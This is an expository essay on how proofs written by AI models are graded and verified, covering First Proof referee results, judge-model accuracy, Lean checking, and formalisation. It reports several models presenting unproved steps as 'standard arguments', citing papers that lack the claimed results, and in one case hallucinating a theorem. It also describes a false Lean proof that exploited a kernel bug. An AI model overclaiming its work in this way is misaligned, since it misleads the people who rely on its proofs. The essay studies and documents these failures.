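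These scores are long out of date. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) reports that systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad later in 2025. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), published by September 2026, describes a method for training Nvidia's Nemotron models for the same standard. The system starts with 128 proofs of a problem and has the same model check each one 64 times. It accepts a proof only if at least 60 checks finish and all of those pass. Judge models, not people, then score the chosen proof from 0 to 7.

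### First Proof: ten research problems

Olympiad problems have short solutions that somebody has already written up. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, instead uses problems from its contributors' own research, with solutions they have kept private. In February 2026, the organisers published a first batch of ten problems, let anyone work on them for a week and then released the solutions. They did not grade the answers, and some were nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

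*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second batch, which the organisers ran themselves. Each problem's contributor had a proof of at most eight pages. Four systems had 24 hours to attempt all ten problems without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. The others were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to plan, write and check a proof: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, Moonshot from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. An error at OpenAI's end left ProofCouncil with no answer to problem 6, so there were 39 solutions.

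Thirty specialists refereed the solutions in June 2026, with two or three reports on each. The editors gave the solutions random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, to hide which system had written them. They then used the reports to place each solution in one of four categories. An error called for minor rather than major revisions if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it and would not need to check the fix. A correct solution had to be rated minor revisions or better, however bad its writing or citations.

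| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The top two categories counted as a pass. Seventeen solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one pass. ProofCouncil solved problem 5, on a randomly perturbed heat equation, by a different route from the contributors', and all three referees rated its solution essentially flawless. Momus had technical trouble during its run, which probably explains some of its failures.

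### The hardest step as a "standard argument"

Abouzaid and colleagues report that referees repeatedly found the systems working through routine parts in meticulous detail but glossing over the most difficult steps. The systems sometimes wrote that a key claim follows from "standard arguments", or cited papers that do not contain the claim. All five of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's failures fit this description.

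| Problem | What ChatGPT offered for the hardest step | What the referees found |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (probability) | Two lemmas attributed to published work | The cited works do not contain them, and a slightly weaker form of one is an open conjecture |
| 4 (geometry) | A "Quoted Theorem" from an earlier paper by the problem's author | The paper has no such theorem, which is practically the statement to prove |
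| 5 (random processes) | A published result, cited as true everywhere | It holds only almost everywhere, and the exceptions were the whole difficulty |
| 8 (matroids) | A vague paragraph, "standard arguments" and several citations | The arguments do not suffice, and the cited works are not relevant |
| 10 (operator algebras) | A citation in place of the main technical result | The approach works, but needs a significant amount of further argument |

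One referee wrote that the solution to problem 4 "hallucinates a theorem from the literature which exactly matches" the one it had to prove, then "trivially deduces the desired theorem from the one it hallucinated". A referee for problem 10 said that the solution "does not prove at all the main technical result needed" and that filling the gap "is by no means obvious or routine".

These are overclaims that appeal to known results, and they are harder to catch than a generalisation from three cases. Any careful reader can see that a solution has tried only n = 1, 3 and 5. But the reader has to look up a cited paper to see that it doesn't contain the theorem, and may need to know the field to see that a theorem doesn't apply. The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate the mistake in problem 5.

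The prompt may have contributed. The wording OpenAI supplied for ChatGPT's runs required a proof or a careful citation for every intermediate statement and included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". A model that follows this literally can never submit a proof with an acknowledged gap. But the prompt can't be the only cause, because ProofCouncil had its own prompts and tried to check citations, yet failed on problem 8 in a similar way. It presented a crucial claim as a fact from the literature and cited two papers, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. After spending a lot of time on the claim, the referees concluded that it is probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

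Problem 3 is simple enough to show what a false appeal to the literature can hide. Some non-negative weights add up to 1, and each is switched on independently with probability p. The problem is to find every p for which, whatever the weights, those switched on total at least p with probability at least p. Two weights of 1/2 rule out every p between 1/2 and 1, because both would have to be on for the total to reach p, and the probability of that is p², which is less than p. Three weights of 1/3 rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2, because at least two would have to be on, and the probability of that is 3p² − 2p³, which is again less than p.

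The contributors suspect that the inequality holds for all p up to 1/3, but they have proved it only for values up to 10^−46. ChatGPT and UCLA's Moonshot each produced a supposed proof for the whole range up to 1/3 that relied on lemmas wrongly attributed to published work. The referees found a counterexample to one of Moonshot's lemmas and rejected both solutions. ProofCouncil's proof covered only the cases where p is 1/k for a whole number k, or 2/k with k at least 6, but it passed with minor revisions.

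A small audit of eight proofs that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three of the first batch's problems found the same habit. Every proof asserted at least one key claim as a "fundamental result" or "standard argument" without justifying it. None contained a confirmed fabricated citation, so checking citations would not have exposed the problem. The audit covers one small model that was already old by 2026, and the tool built to detect such claims caught them in only half of the proofs.

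### What happens to an admitted gap

Referees rejected very different kinds of solutions in the second batch. On problem 4, they rejected both ProofCouncil's solution, which made real progress beyond the existing literature and stated clearly that it had not proved the main result, and ChatGPT's, which invented a theorem and declared the problem solved. At least three other rejected solutions also stated that they were incomplete: Moonshot's on problem 5 and Momus's on problems 2 and 5. Momus was less consistent on problem 9, where it began by saying it had only a partial solution but then mostly wrote as if it had a complete one.

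The reports often mention such admissions, but the four categories do not record them. The olympiad marks had the same limitation, as o3's two candid attempts show. The grades alone are enough to count the solutions with serious gaps, but not to calculate an overclaim rate, which depends on whether the text presented the gaps as proved.

First Proof's third batch, in October 2026, partly changed this. It introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one (First Proof, 2026). Thirty reviewers again graded anonymised solutions to ten unpublished problems, now with separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution needed at least 0.5 to count as correct (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). Blank answers and acknowledged partial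 results both scored zero, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field.

Suppose that a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1. A system that gives its proof a 40 per cent chance of being right can expect 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points from submitting it as complete, so it should withhold the proof or state the gap. In the second batch, it would have lost no points by submitting the proof as complete. But the new scale still gives a useful partial result no more points than a blank page.

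The table combines these results with the base models listed on First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) page.

| System | Main base model | Correct, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | No harness | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open weights) | 0 |

Siege, a harness from Anthropic, declined to answer five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. Counting only correct answers treats a blank the same as a wrong proof, so it hides Siege's choice to leave problems unanswered, which the new scoring was meant to encourage. Another system, Humanize, submitted answers with major errors throughout.

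Every problem had at least one correct solution, a clear improvement on the June batch, but *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed. A solution could also count as correct if it had minor errors that were easy to fix. Attribution remained a weakness. Reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

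### How far graders agree

All these results depend on experts being able to tell a proof from an argument with a gap. Inglis and colleagues reported in 2013 that mathematicians disagree about whether an argument is a proof, and graders have also disagreed about models' proofs.

Ma and colleagues had five experts with olympiad or Putnam experience grade 435 proofs from 0 to 7. More than one expert graded 41 per cent of the proofs, and their scores were within a point of each other 87.5 per cent of the time. In the remaining one case in eight, two experts using the same marking scheme differed by at least two points, and these differences were settled by discussion.

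First Proof's referees mostly agreed about whether a solution should pass, but they had trouble with the boundaries between categories. They debated whether to reject ProofCouncil's attempt at problem 8 or ask for major revisions, and one referee placed ChatGPT's attempt at problem 10 between the same two categories. Everyone could see the gap in each solution, but the referees had to estimate how much work it would take to fill. That estimate depends on how much each referee already knows, which is Thurston's point about audiences.

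### Judge models compared with experts

*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested judge models on university mathematics. Five models attempted 272 proof problems at late undergraduate or early graduate level, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the results. The experts scored each proof on a six-value scale from 0 to 1, where 0.9 allowed a missing edge case or a thin explanation and 0.75 meant a small error. A proof needed at least 0.9 to pass, and 67.7 per cent did. Seven judge models then graded the same proofs.

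The table shows three of the judges. The last column, and the second-to-last for Llama and GPT, follow from the other published rates.

| Judge model | Proofs it passed | Share of experts' fails that it passed | Share of experts' passes that it failed | Share of its passes that experts had failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% | 17% |
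| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 18% |

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate is the closest to the experts' 67.7 per cent, but only because its wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel out. It passed two in five of the proofs that the experts had failed. Gonzalez and colleagues consider GPT-5.2 Pro the strongest judge, but the experts had failed about one in six of the proofs it passed.

These rates probably overstate the judges' errors somewhat. A judge that gave 0.9 to a proof the experts scored 0.75 counts as having passed a flawed proof, though the two scores are adjacent on the scale. The judges also had to give a score before justifying it, which handicaps models that do not reason before they answer. But GPT-5.2 Pro drafted the marking rubrics that the experts then revised, which may have favoured it.

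Some individual errors are harder to excuse. One solution contained only a restatement of the theorem and the words "We prove both directions separatel", breaking off mid-word. The experts gave it 0, but five judge models gave it between 0.5 and 0.75. In another case, OpenAI's o3-deep-research had to prove a statement about maps φ that preserve sums and products of the numbers a + b√5, where a and b are rational. The proof needed the fact that φ(q) = q for every rational q, but the model assumed this fact while proving it. An expert gave the solution 0.5. All seven judge models missed the circularity, and Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 gave full marks.

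The fact that φ fixes every rational number takes two lines to prove. Since φ(1) = 1 and φ preserves sums, φ(n) = n for every whole number n. Then n × φ(m/n) = φ(m) = m, so φ(m/n) = m/n. Many algebraists would accept this fact without proof, so the solution might have scored higher if it had given no argument.

The judges' strictness also varied by subject, so a judge can mark down a standard step for lacking proof in one subject and miss a real gap in another. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores averaged 0.36 higher than the experts'. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 gave scores about 0.15 lower than the experts did. The experts accepted routine steps that the models marked down for not being written out.

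Judges could also fail to penalize a limit that a proof stated openly. Asked to prove that any cut in a graph splits into minimal cuts, GPT-5 Pro explicitly assumed that the graph was finite, though the theorem also covers infinite graphs. The expert deducted marks for the loss of generality, but nearly all the judges gave full marks, and GPT-5.2 Pro's justification listed the finite graph among the solution's merits. Although GPT-5 Pro had stated the assumption, a reader who saw only the judges' scores would think that it had proved the whole theorem.

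### What a marking scheme adds

Ma and colleagues looked for ways to make judge models more accurate. They used 145 competition problems, with one proof each from o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and gave the judges different amounts of help. The most useful aid was a marking scheme, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from a reference solution. The scheme for the polynomial problem that Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking got wrong divides the proof like this:

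1. One point for reducing the problem to n = k + 1. If P had only real roots, one could keep k + 1 of its factors and discard the rest.
2. Two points for counting. Dividing P by each of its n factors in turn gives n polynomials of degree k. Each has a zero coefficient, which can't be the first or the last, so only n − 2 positions are left. Two of the polynomials must have a zero in the same position.
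3. Two points for comparing those two polynomials. They are (x + r)Q and (x + s)Q, with the same Q and with r different from s. If b_m is the coefficient of x^m in Q, then b_(m−1) + r·b_m and b_(m−1) + s·b_m are both zero for some m. Subtracting gives b_m = 0, and then b_(m−1) = 0.
4. Two points for showing that a polynomial with distinct real roots cannot have two neighbouring zero coefficients. Differentiate it until those two are the constant and linear terms. Each derivative still has distinct real roots, but without those two terms it would have a repeated root at 0.

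The scheme gives no credit for "specific examples only", so a judge that follows it should not accept Flash Thinking's argument. The next table shows how far each judge's scores were from the experts' scores on the seven-point scale, first with only general instructions and then with the marking scheme and a reference solution. Bias is the average amount by which the judge scored too high.

| Judge model | Average error, unaided → aided | Bias, unaided → aided |
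|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 → 0.96 | +0.92 → −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 → 1.06 | +1.03 → +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 → 1.34 | +1.50 → +0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 → 1.36 | +2.58 → +0.73 |

Every judge was too generous without help, and o3 overrated the worst proofs most. It gave proofs that the experts had scored from 0 to 2 an average of 1.7 points too many. Taking the median of five aided runs of o3, a method Ma and colleagues call ProofGrader, reduced its error slightly, to 0.93.

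They also used it to pick the best of 16 proofs of the same problem, a common test of whether a judge could serve as a training reward. The experts gave its choices an average of 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for the best proof in each group. The choices of a version of o3 that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48, because it could not rank the proofs within each group.

A marking scheme does not make a weak judge reliable, though. Petrov and colleagues gave o3-mini the marking scheme and a verified solution for each olympiad problem, and it still awarded its own solutions an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while human graders gave them 0.9. Even ProofGrader sometimes rewarded solutions that followed the structure of the scheme but relied on a false central claim. When Ma and colleagues replaced the scheme with a newly generated one, o3's accuracy fell, although it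 still had the reference solution. A judge checking a new theorem usually has neither a scheme nor a reference solution, so the errors judges make without these aids are a better guide to how it will perform.

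## What a proof assistant can certify about a step

A proof assistant checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. It doesn't need a marking scheme or a reference solution, so it can check the first proof of a theorem. But a person or a model first has to write both the statement and the proof in the program's own language.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to Thomas Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Leo de Moura introduced it in 2013, and its users have since built Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that any new proof can use.

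A Lean file states a theorem and then usually gives a series of commands called tactics. Lean keeps a list of goals, which are the statements still to be proved, and the assumptions available for each. A tactic either closes a goal or replaces it with others. The tactics assemble a complete proof in Lean's internal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that proof. A tactic can be complicated or even faulty without doing much harm, because the kernel should reject any invalid proof it produces.

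### One claim in three files

Adding up the odd numbers one at a time gives 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, which suggests that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². The first file checks this for every n up to 100.

```
import Mathlib

theorem odds_to_100 : ∀ n : ℕ, n < 101 →
    ∑ k ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * k + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  decide +kernel
```

Here `Finset.range n` contains the whole numbers from 0 to n − 1, so 2k + 1 runs through the first n odd numbers. The tactic `decide` settles a statement by calculation, which works because Lean has a procedure for checking every number below a bound, as a user explains in the Zulip Chat Archive (2022), a record of the Lean discussion forum. Lean accepts the file without a warning.

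The theorem Lean accepted covers only the 101 numbers from 0 to 100, and its statement includes that bound. If the author deletes `n < 101 →`, `decide` stops with an error because it has no procedure for checking infinitely many numbers. In prose, a writer can check a hundred cases and then state the formula for every n, and the sentence will still read well.

The second file states the formula for every n, gives no proof, and then uses it.

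```
import Mathlib

theorem sum_first_n_odds (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ k ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * k + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  sorry

theorem first_thousand :
    ∑ k ∈ Finset.range 1000, (2 * k + 1) = 1000 ^ 2 :=
  sum_first_n_odds 1000
```

In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) calls it a universal proof because it closes any goal, true or false. If one theorem uses `sorry` and a second depends entirely on the first, Lean compiles the file but warns only about the first.

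In *does lean use the proof of a lemma when applying it?*, the forum user rzeta0 (2024) was surprised that using a lemma with no proof did not cause an error. Another user explained that Lean uses only a theorem's statement when applying it. The line `#print axioms first_thousand` exposes the gap by listing every axiom that the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. The list includes `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told rzeta0 that `sorry` is "viral", in the sense that it carries over to every theorem that depends on it.

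The third file replaces `sorry` with a proof by induction, which shows that the formula holds for 0 and that whenever it holds for a number m, it also holds for m + 1. The proof is lightly edited from the one in *A Formal Proof That the Sum of the First n Odd Naturals* (2026).

```
import Mathlib

theorem sum_first_n_odds (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ k ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * k + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  -- first the case n = 0, then the step from m to m + 1
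  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ m hyp =>
    rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, hyp]
    ring
```

For n = 0 the sum is empty, and `simp` confirms that 0 = 0². For n = m + 1, `hyp` is the assumption that the first m odd numbers add up to m². The `rw` line splits off the last odd number, 2m + 1, and uses `hyp` to replace the rest with m². The remaining goal is m² + (2m + 1) = (m + 1)², which `ring` proves by multiplying out. Without `ring`, Lean reports an error and displays that equation as an unsolved goal.

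Lean gives no warning for the finished file, and `#print axioms` shows nothing beyond the three standard axioms of Lean's logic. If we add `first_thousand` to this file, its list shows nothing beyond those axioms either, although its text is unchanged.

### What the list of axioms shows

Lean works out the list of axioms from the proof itself, so the author cannot forget to mention a gap, as the writer of a prose proof can. Jaffe and Quinn wanted the word "speculative" in a paper's title so that the warning would appear wherever the paper was cited. In Lean, `sorryAx` automatically appears in the axiom list of every theorem that depends on the gap, directly or indirectly. *Tracking uses of sorry* documents a further command that names a theorem where the gap lies.

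The list is coarse, though, because the same `sorry` can stand for a pattern that held in a million cases, a rough estimate, or a famous theorem that nobody has yet added to Mathlib. An author can instead declare a known theorem as an axiom, which then appears in the list under its own name, but Lean cannot check that a new axiom is true. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* shows how a single false axiom lets an author prove that 2 = 5.

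An assumption can also be part of the theorem's statement, in which case it won't appear in the list. Mangerel's theorem about even numbers assumed the generalised Riemann hypothesis. A Lean version could have had a clean list, so a reader would have had to read the statement to find the assumption.

If an author writes `decide +native`, Lean does the calculation with compiled code, which is faster than using the kernel. Lean marks the result as depending on an extra axiom, because the kernel accepts the compiled code's answer without checking it.

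A clean list is only as reliable as the kernel, which has had bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that contained no `sorry`. (The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd.) De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that the file exploited a bug in the kernel's handling of certain definitions. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers released a fix within an hour of his report.

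The Lean Language Reference recommends stronger checks for proofs from untrusted sources, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. Its section *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a tool called `comparator`, which builds the file in isolation, compares its theorem with a trusted copy of the statement, and can run the proof through several independently written kernels. To pass all the kernels, a false proof would have to exploit a fault in each one.

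### Formalising prose sentence by sentence

Most models write their solutions in prose, so Lean can't check them directly. A model can formalise the whole proof and run the result, but then a mistake in one line makes the whole proof fail. *StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) instead formalises one sentence at a time. A language model translates each sentence into Isabelle, another proof assistant, which checks it along with the sentences before it. If a sentence fails, the system keeps the earlier ones and retries only the one that failed.

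If a sentence fails but the user believes it, the user can put it on hold and continue. Sentences that passed have a green background, and those on hold have a yellow one. The yellow marks a step assumed without proof, as `sorry` does.

Hu and colleagues tested the system on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with correct worked solutions, using the small model Llama 3 8B as translator. In a single attempt, the system fully verified 6.1 per cent of the solutions, compared with 5.3 per cent when the same model translated whole solutions. The table shows how retries helped.

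| Sentences verified | One attempt | Up to ten retries per failed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 50.5% |
| At least half | 14.6% | 38.1% |
| All | 6.1% | 27.9% |

An earlier system that translates whole solutions verified 25.3 per cent of them with 64 attempts. Hu and colleagues allow ten attempts per sentence, so a typical solution of four or five sentences can take 40 or 50. They count this as ten when they say they use fewer attempts than the earlier system.

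The solutions were all supposed to be correct, but 72 per cent of them failed somewhere even with retries, so the failures reflect the translator more than the mathematics. When Hu and colleagues reworded the solutions to 100 number theory problems by hand to suit the system, the number that passed completely rose from 6 to 12.

### Why a step can fail

The program may report an error on a sentence for at least three reasons: the step is wrong, the writer skipped something the program needs, or the translator misread the sentence.

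The sentence "adding the next odd number to n² gives (n + 1)²" is correct, because the next odd number after the first n is 2n + 1. A translator that uses the formula for the nth odd number, 2n − 1, might write n² + (2n − 1) = (n + 1)², which is false. The proof assistant would rightly reject this formula, and a careless reader of its report would attribute the translator's error to the original sentence.

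Skipping steps is just as common. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* how prose proofs leave out minor implications that a human reader can supply but a formal proof must justify. To make translation easier, they first rewrite the prose, replacing words such as "similarly" and "obviously" with explicit steps.

The weaker the translator, the less a failure shows. Suppose that half of a batch of solutions are correct, and that a system passes 28 per cent of the correct ones, as StepProof did, and none of the others. After a failure, the chance that a solution is correct is

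(0.5 × 0.72) ÷ (0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 42 per cent,

hardly lower than the 50 per cent it started with. With a system that passes 95 per cent of correct solutions, the chance would fall to about 5 per cent.

A pass can also mislead, because the translator may supply a proof that the model didn't give. Suppose a model writes that the first n odd numbers add up to n² "because this holds for n = 1, 2 and 3." A capable translator could produce the induction in the third file, and the program would certify the claim even though the model's only support for it was three cases. Wang and colleagues' method carries this risk because it regenerates any prose proof that isn't rigorous at all. On some problems it also advises the translator to ignore the original proof and check every case.

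(Checking every case is a deduction when there are finitely many. One of their examples concerns whole numbers a, m and c, none of them negative, that add up to 12. The claim is that amc + am + mc + ac is at most 112. The prose proof notes that the expression equals (a + 1)(m + 1)(c + 1) − 13, which is largest when all three numbers are 4. The Lean proof simply goes through every value from 0 to 12 for each number.)

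Translation has improved greatly since these experiments. Hales writes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In 2026 Anthropic's system generated a formal proof of Fermat's last theorem in 11 days. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026) explains how mathematicians can verify their own papers if they have a subscription to a leading AI model, with no other requirements.

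With enough effort, formalisation can also show why a proof fails. On 20 November 2026 a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo appeared, claiming to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that about ninety people and their coding agents formalised the draft in Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. More importantly, they showed that the whole argument rested on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, which left everything still to prove. The false statements alone would not have shown that the proof failed, because an author can often repair a misprint or a missing condition.

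### Giving every step a type

Much reasoning is hard to express in Lean at all, such as a plan for moving a robot around a room. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, use a looser language in which every step has one of four types:

- ASSUME introduces a premise from the problem.
- COMPUTE gives a calculation that a program can run.
- DEDUCE draws a conclusion from named earlier claims by a named rule.
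- CONCLUDE gives the final answer.

The model that solves the problem still writes ordinary prose. One language model lists the problem's facts, assumptions and constraints without seeing the solution, so it can't invent an assumption to justify a bad step. Another then translates the solution into typed steps. If a check fails, the solver gets a report of which step failed and tries to repair that step.

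A program checks that each step relies only on earlier ones, reruns the calculations and tests any constraint it can evaluate. It cannot check most deductions, so a language model judges those. The inference rules include "if A implies B, and A is true, then B is true", but a fallback called direct deduction covers steps that fit no other rule.

Suppose a model has to add up the first 100 odd numbers. It works out the first five sums, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, infers that the sum is always n², and answers 10,000. The five small sums and 100² become COMPUTE steps, and the program confirms them all. "The sum is always n²" would probably become a DEDUCE step, by direct deduction from the five sums. VeryTrace has no type for a generalisation from cases, so only the language model that judges deductions can reject the step. VeryTrace makes the weak step easy to find and lists its premises beside it,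 but it relies on the same kind of judge that missed so many flaws in university proofs.

Zhong and colleagues report that the system improved accuracy on competition mathematics, robot planning and puzzles about family relationships. These gains are useful, but they do not show that the types are accurate, since the solution above also has the right answer.

### Proofs that need no translation

A tester can do without a translator by asking models to write proofs in a formal notation whose rules fit in a short prompt. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) does this with a benchmark called ProofGrid. Its 15 tasks require models to write proofs, check them, restore hidden parts and fill gaps. The problems use abstract symbols, so models can't rely on what they know about the subject.

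A typical small proof in this kind of logic derives "not A" from "if A then B" and "not B". Assuming A gives B, which contradicts "not B", so A must be false. The checker ignores minor slips in notation and reports the first real error in the reasoning, so a model that misplaces a bracket gets a different result from one that draws an invalid conclusion.

On the basic proof-writing task, GPT-4.1 scored 35 per cent, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94 per cent. On a harder one, o3 scored 22 per cent and o4-mini scored 6 per cent. o4-mini had reportedly scored 99.5 per cent on the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong American school students. These models all date from 2025, and later ones are probably much better. Arkoudas and Batzoglou write that the leading systems now do well on several of the basic tasks, but that no model they tested can do some of the hardest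 ones.

ProofGrid also compared the proofs that models wrote with the same models' judgements of single inferences. Models, including the best ones, often wrote an invalid step in a proof and then rejected the same step when they saw it in isolation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet similarly recognised most of its own shortcuts in Putnam solutions, but there the grader was also a language model. In ProofGrid a program decides which steps are invalid, so a judge's mistakes can't explain the inconsistency.

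### The statement that Lean checked

Lean certifies that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but it cannot know whether that is the statement the author had in mind. The odd numbers give an easy example. Someone who thinks of them as 2k − 1 might change the formula in the third file to

```
∑ k ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * k - 1) = (n - 1) ^ 2
```

For n = 3, this adds up the values for k = 0, 1 and 2. Subtraction of whole numbers in Lean stops at 0, so the values are 0, 1 and 3, which add up to 2². The formula is true for every n and has a proof, so Lean would accept it under the name `sum_first_n_odds`, even though it is about the first n − 1 odd numbers. The theorem's name is a prose label, and Lean does not check whether it matches the formula.

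Buzzard discusses a similar slip in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog. His example looks like Fermat's last theorem, that a^n + b^n never equals c^n when n is at least 3. The code lets a, b and c be any members of ℕ, which in Lean includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false, so the mistake is discovered as soon as someone tries to prove it. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because it can be proved without anyone noticing the mistake.

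OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, with Lean code for about 290 of the theorems. Buzzard estimates that in some 38 of those cases, or 13 per cent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive but lesser result. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who sees a paper with a Lean file could easily assume that it does. Describing such a paper as "checked in Lean" would be an overclaim, even if the file itself has been checked.

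Long definitions make the problem worse. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Understanding the theorem's formal statement requires about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, since a random slip in defining one of the groups would probably make the list wrong and the theorem false. But this evidence is still non-deductive, and it supports the one part of the project that Lean cannot certify.

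In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other specialists support a large, coordinated effort but are deeply concerned by calls to do it as quickly as possible, because they fear that rushing could do lasting harm.

### Certainty without understanding

This difficulty did not arise for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already contained a statement of it that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. So when Alpöge released the proof he had found with Claude, people could focus on whether the code proved that statement.

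The Lean and Mathlib communities needed about a day to check the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and that two independent tools confirmed that its theorem matched Mathlib's statement. Several kernels accepted the proof, including two with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own check of all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof has no gaps.

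No human has read all 17 million lines of the claimed proof. At one line per second for eight hours a day, that would take about 590 days. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge published no conventional paper, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

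In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that such a result lacks what makes proof valuable. They write that a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, because a mathematician can in principle check it alone. For that, the proof must be intelligible and its ideas shareable. They acknowledge that ordinary proofs are full of gaps and tacit assumptions. The usual explanation for why these proofs still establish their conclusions is that someone could turn them into complete formal ones, which makes formal proof look like the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal that includes understanding.

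Hales had set out different priorities a month before the Riemann proof. He cares most that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough to support science and civilisation. An engineer or cryptographer who relies on a theorem needs it to be true and may never need to know why. For that purpose, a proof that several kernels have accepted is better than a readable one with a mistake in it.

The point about taking someone's word seems weaker than the point about understanding. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check, and they are then trusting a program they can inspect. Readers of an ordinary paper also rely on others whenever it cites a theorem they haven't checked, as Thurston did when he learned which results he could quote. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that the check explains nothing. A mathematician who wants to adapt the argument to another problem has to know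 its main ideas, and a list of three axioms doesn't show them.

McBurnett's essay does not answer them directly, but it offers a reason to think the triumph need not stay empty. Within days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had worked with Claude to shorten the proof to about 300,000 lines, and Jimmie Adriazola had published a 73-page account identifying the steps he took on trust. Rubinstein directed Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a 265-page explanation in the style of classical number theory. His draft of 22 November reduces the central inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. It also identifies what it takes from the Lean code and lists what remains to be written up.

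## Judging arguments that cannot be proved

A proof assistant can certify that a conclusion follows from its premises, but in philosophy, ethics and strategy people mostly disagree about the premises. No proof will settle whether utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total well-being they produce, is the right moral theory. A reader can still judge how strongly an argument supports it and how much an objection weakens that argument. To mark its steps accurately in these subjects, a model has to judge degrees of support.

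### Rating critiques instead of conclusions

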